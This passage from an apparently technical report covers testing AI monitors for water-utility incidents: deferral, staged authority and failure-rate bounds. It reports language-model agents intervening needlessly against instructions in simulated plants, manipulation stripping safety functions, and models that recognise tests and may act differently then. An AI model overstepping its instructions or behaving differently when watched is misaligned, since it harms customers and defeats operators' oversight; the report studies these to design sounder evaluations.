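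BATADAL is a simulation of a network called C-Town, with hourly readings and 14 attacks, seven of them in the final test period. It contains no real measurements and no water-quality data, as *AquaSense-ICS* (2026) notes, so it can't show whether a monitor would recognise contamination. In the original competition between seven algorithms, the only one based on a physical model of the network did best, according to *Breaking the Flow and the Bank* (2025).

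In *PIA*, a language model wrote physical checks for the same network, such as checking that a pump has no flow when it is off. When Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the checks, they found all seven test attacks in four of five attempts and six in the other. They also kept the alarm on for most of every attack but one, whereas the six conventional detectors tended to lose track of attacks hidden by falsified readings. This is a large improvement, but seven attacks are very few. A detector that misses a third of such attacks would still find all seven about one time in 17.

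Neither dataset tests whether a monitor defers when it should. Both label readings as normal or under attack, but they include no reviewer for the monitor to ask, no penalty for closing a valve and no record of the best response.

### Language-model agents in simulated plants

Simulators that respond to an agent's actions come closer to testing deferral. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) put language models in charge of a simulated chemical plant. The models could change the plant's settings, start prepared procedures, shut it down or do nothing.

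The models intervened in 40 of the 60 runs in which the plant would have recovered by itself. They were instructed to leave such disturbances alone and had an exact forecast of the next six hours if they did. One needless intervention tripped the plant's safety system. Only three of all 156 runs ended in a trip, so the models did very well judged by trips alone. The plant's full conventional control system handled the same disturbances with no trips, no needless interventions and higher production.

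All three trips followed actions that had each passed a safety check. The check simulated one action at a time for six hours, but the harm came from several actions together over a longer period. A utility that tests valve closures one at a time could overlook the same problem.

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) tested agents on 20 fault scenarios in a simulated reactor and distillation column. Without an agent, 18 scenarios stopped the plant. The three more capable models reduced this to between five and eight in most configurations, but a bad action could also stop the plant sooner. When a tank was leaking, one agent lowered the tank's target level, and the plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began instead of 36.

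In four scenarios with a loss of cooling, no single action available to the agent could keep the plant within safe limits. The right choice was to pass the problem to a person, but the agent gets no credit for that under a score that counts only plant stops. The simulation also paused while the agent decided. The slowest configuration averaged almost seven minutes per decision, about as long as the plant took to trip after one of the faults. A test of deferral should keep the simulation running while the agent and the reviewer decide.

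*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) has agents look for combinations of failures that would overload a power grid. A hidden program recalculates the physics and scores each agent's report, so a persuasive but wrong report gets no credit. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026) lists other recent tests, including one in which repeated manipulation led teams of language models to lose critical safety functions in a simulated nuclear control room. None of the tests it lists falsified the evidence that both the agent and its safety check relied on. An intruder in a water utility's control system might falsify such evidence, so utilities should include this in their own tests.

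### From old data to limited authority

A utility can test a monitor in five stages, starting with those that can't affect customers.

| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of old data | False alarms and proposed shut-offs during ordinary operations | Misses, because the records contain few or no real events |
| Injected incidents | Detection, delay and choice of response for known contaminants and attacks | Performance on events that the test's designers did not think of |
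| Silent running | Behaviour on live data, including broken sensors and unfamiliar conditions | Whether operators would respond well to the monitor, or its actions would work |
| Staffed drills | How quickly the monitor and staff reach a safe state, and whether staff catch its mistakes | How often rare mistakes happen, because drills are few |
| Limited authority | The real effects of small, reversible actions | Whether the monitor is fit to close a district's only main |

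For the replay, engineers should tune the monitor on earlier data and test it on later data that covers every season. In EPA's comparison, three months of tuning data were not enough for station G, where pumping patterns and typical readings changed during the year. The replay should give the monitor only the maintenance logs and customer complaints that were available at each moment. A log entry added the next morning would give the monitor information that the night operator did not have.

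A utility can test its detector with EPA's *Event Detection System Deployment, Integration, and Evaluation System (EDDIES)*, free software that adds simulated contamination to the utility's own readings and scores the detector. These altered readings can test an alarm, but they can't test a decision to close a valve because they stay the same after the valve closes. Testing that decision requires a simulator of the whole network, including cases where the water is clean and closing the valve cuts off customers' supply.

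During silent running, the monitor receives live data and records what it would have done. Operators should not see its output, or nobody will know whether they would have found a problem without it. Staff should investigate cases where the monitor and the operators disagreed, plus a random sample of cases where neither found a problem. The utility needs a rule for alerting operators during the test if the monitor finds strong evidence of a real danger. EPA gives similar advice for ordinary detectors, telling utilities to adjust a new program off-line before they start responding to its alerts.

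Drills should mix simulated incidents, including some at night, with ordinary alerts. Some of the monitor's proposals should be wrong, to test whether reviewers approve them without checking. The drill system must not be connected to real valves or public messaging, and staff need a way to end the drill immediately if a real alarm arrives.

A utility could begin by giving the monitor limited authority, such as permission to isolate a spare tank for an hour. If the monitor uses that authority well, that would be evidence for letting it isolate other spare tanks, but very weak evidence for letting it close the only main, where a mistake would do far more harm. Before each stage, the utility should decide which results would let the monitor advance and which would return it to an earlier stage.

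### Cases that differ in only one respect

A monitor that always asks a person can look prudent in all five stages. Testers can check whether it is weighing the right things by giving it pairs of cases that differ in one fact and seeing whether its choice changes when it should.

The table starts from the earlier example, in which the probability of contamination is 3 per cent and the reviewer is always right, but waiting for the review loses 20 per cent of the benefit of isolating. In this simulation, the monitor has permission to isolate the district.

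| Case | Loss if it isolates | Loss if it does nothing | Loss if it asks | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 0.97 | 1.47 | 0.59 | Ask |
| Stored water keeps the taps running, so a needless isolation does only 0.1 units of harm | 0.10 | 1.47 | 0.59 | Isolate |
| The log shows a pump start that explains the readings, so the probability falls to 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.35 | Do nothing |
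| The reviewer can't answer until 80% of the benefit is gone | 0.97 | 1.47 | 1.48 | Isolate |
| The station has a different name | 0.97 | 1.47 | 0.59 | Ask |

A monitor that always asks gets the first and last cases right and the other three wrong. Testers should therefore give credit for a pair only if both answers are right. The last case is a control, because the station's name should not affect the monitor's choice. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so testers should run each case several times.

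When the monitor fails a pair, its stated probability helps to explain why. If it still reports 3 per cent after reading about the pump start, it has misjudged the evidence. If it reports 0.5 per cent and asks anyway, the fault is in its decision rule, which is much easier to fix.

Two of Alhazmi's scenarios are close to such a pair. Both involve the same loss of a raw material, but the second also has a higher production target. Basic control handles the loss by itself in the first scenario but trips in the second. An agent that always intervenes could look perfect on the second scenario, and only the first would show that it intervenes unnecessarily.

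### How many years without a failure

If a monitor has probability p of failing in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So if a monitor has no failures in n such trials, we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n.

The same rule works for time. To show that a monitor causes fewer than one needless shut-off a decade, or 0.1 a year, a utility needs 3 ÷ 0.1 = 30 system-years without a needless shut-off. A system-year is one monitor watching one system for a year. If one needless shut-off happens during the test, the requirement rises to about 47 system-years, or 63 if there are two.

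A good monitor can also fail this test by chance. A monitor that averages one needless shut-off per century has a 26 per cent chance of causing at least one in 30 system-years. A monitor that never acts will always pass, so the utility also has to test for misses. Showing that a monitor misses fewer than 5 per cent of incidents takes about 60 incidents without a miss. If each system has one real incident every 20 years, that would take 1,200 system-years, so the utility has to simulate the incidents, and the result applies only to incidents like the simulated ones.

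The trials also have to be independent. EPA's 576 incidents shared only 24 starting times, so they count as far fewer than 576 independent trials. Running the same incident through a simulator a thousand times with slightly different doses also produces trials that are not independent.

#### Pooling across utilities

Thirty utilities could collect 30 system-years of data by running the monitor silently for one year, or three utilities could replay ten years of records each. Replay is much quicker, but it is a valid test only if nobody used those records to build or tune the monitor and the networks still work much as they did then.

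Pooling results across sites can hide one bad site. Suppose 29 monitors never cause a needless shut-off and a thirtieth causes one a year on average. There is a 37 per cent chance that the group gets through a year without any and appears to meet the target, even though customers at one utility can expect about one needless shut-off a year. This is a realistic concern, because CANARY's false-alert rate differed about 35-fold between EPA's stations. Utilities should report results for each site and pool only systems with similar water, sensors and valves.

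Sites that share a model can also fail together. If 30 utilities test the monitor during the same mild winter, none of them learns what it does when pipes freeze. A faulty software update could also reach all of them on the same night. Thirty years of experience spread over many seasons is therefore better evidence than one year of experience at 30 utilities.

#### When the monitor or the network changes

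A bound from a test applies only to the monitor and conditions that were tested. If the developer replaces the language model, or the utility adds a new water source, the count should in principle start again. If it restarted after every small update, the test would never finish, so a utility could freeze the version that has authority and run its replacement silently alongside it. Before the switch, engineers can run both versions on the same old data, injected incidents and paired cases, and examine every case where their choices differ.

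### When a model recognises a test

Simulated incidents often contain clues that they are simulated. For example, all four starting times that EPA shows for station A fall exactly on the hour. C-Town has been public for years, so a language model's training data may include descriptions of its attacks. A model that recognises a test might behave more carefully than usual, or dismiss the alarm as an exercise. Either way, its score would be a poor guide to how it behaves outside tests.

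Researchers can remove some of the clues that reveal the network or the answer. Mu and colleagues fixed their methods before generating the test cases and scanned the evidence for words that were such clues. In *PIA*, replacing the plant description with one sentence and renaming the signals lowered Opus's score only from 0.878 to 0.858 on a scale from 0 to 1. This suggests the model did not depend on recognising the network's name, although the readings were unchanged.

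Testers can also check whether the monitor behaves differently when told it is being tested, by giving it matched cases and labelling half of them as an exercise. If the label changes how often it defers, its test results may not carry over to real operations. Detecting a change in the deferral rate from 10 to 20 per cent would take about 200 cases of each kind. Testers can't use this comparison to detect a monitor that recognises the unlabelled cases as tests too. To make that recognition harder, engineers can hide injected incidents in the live data during silent running. They can then train a simple classifier to pick out the injected incidents. If the classifier succeeds, the monitor may be able to identify them too.

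No such check is conclusive, so the utility should continue the comparison after it gives the monitor authority. If the monitor asked a person about 12 per cent of ordinary pump-related alerts during testing but asks about only 3 per cent of similar alerts in service, the utility should withdraw that authority until someone has explained the difference.
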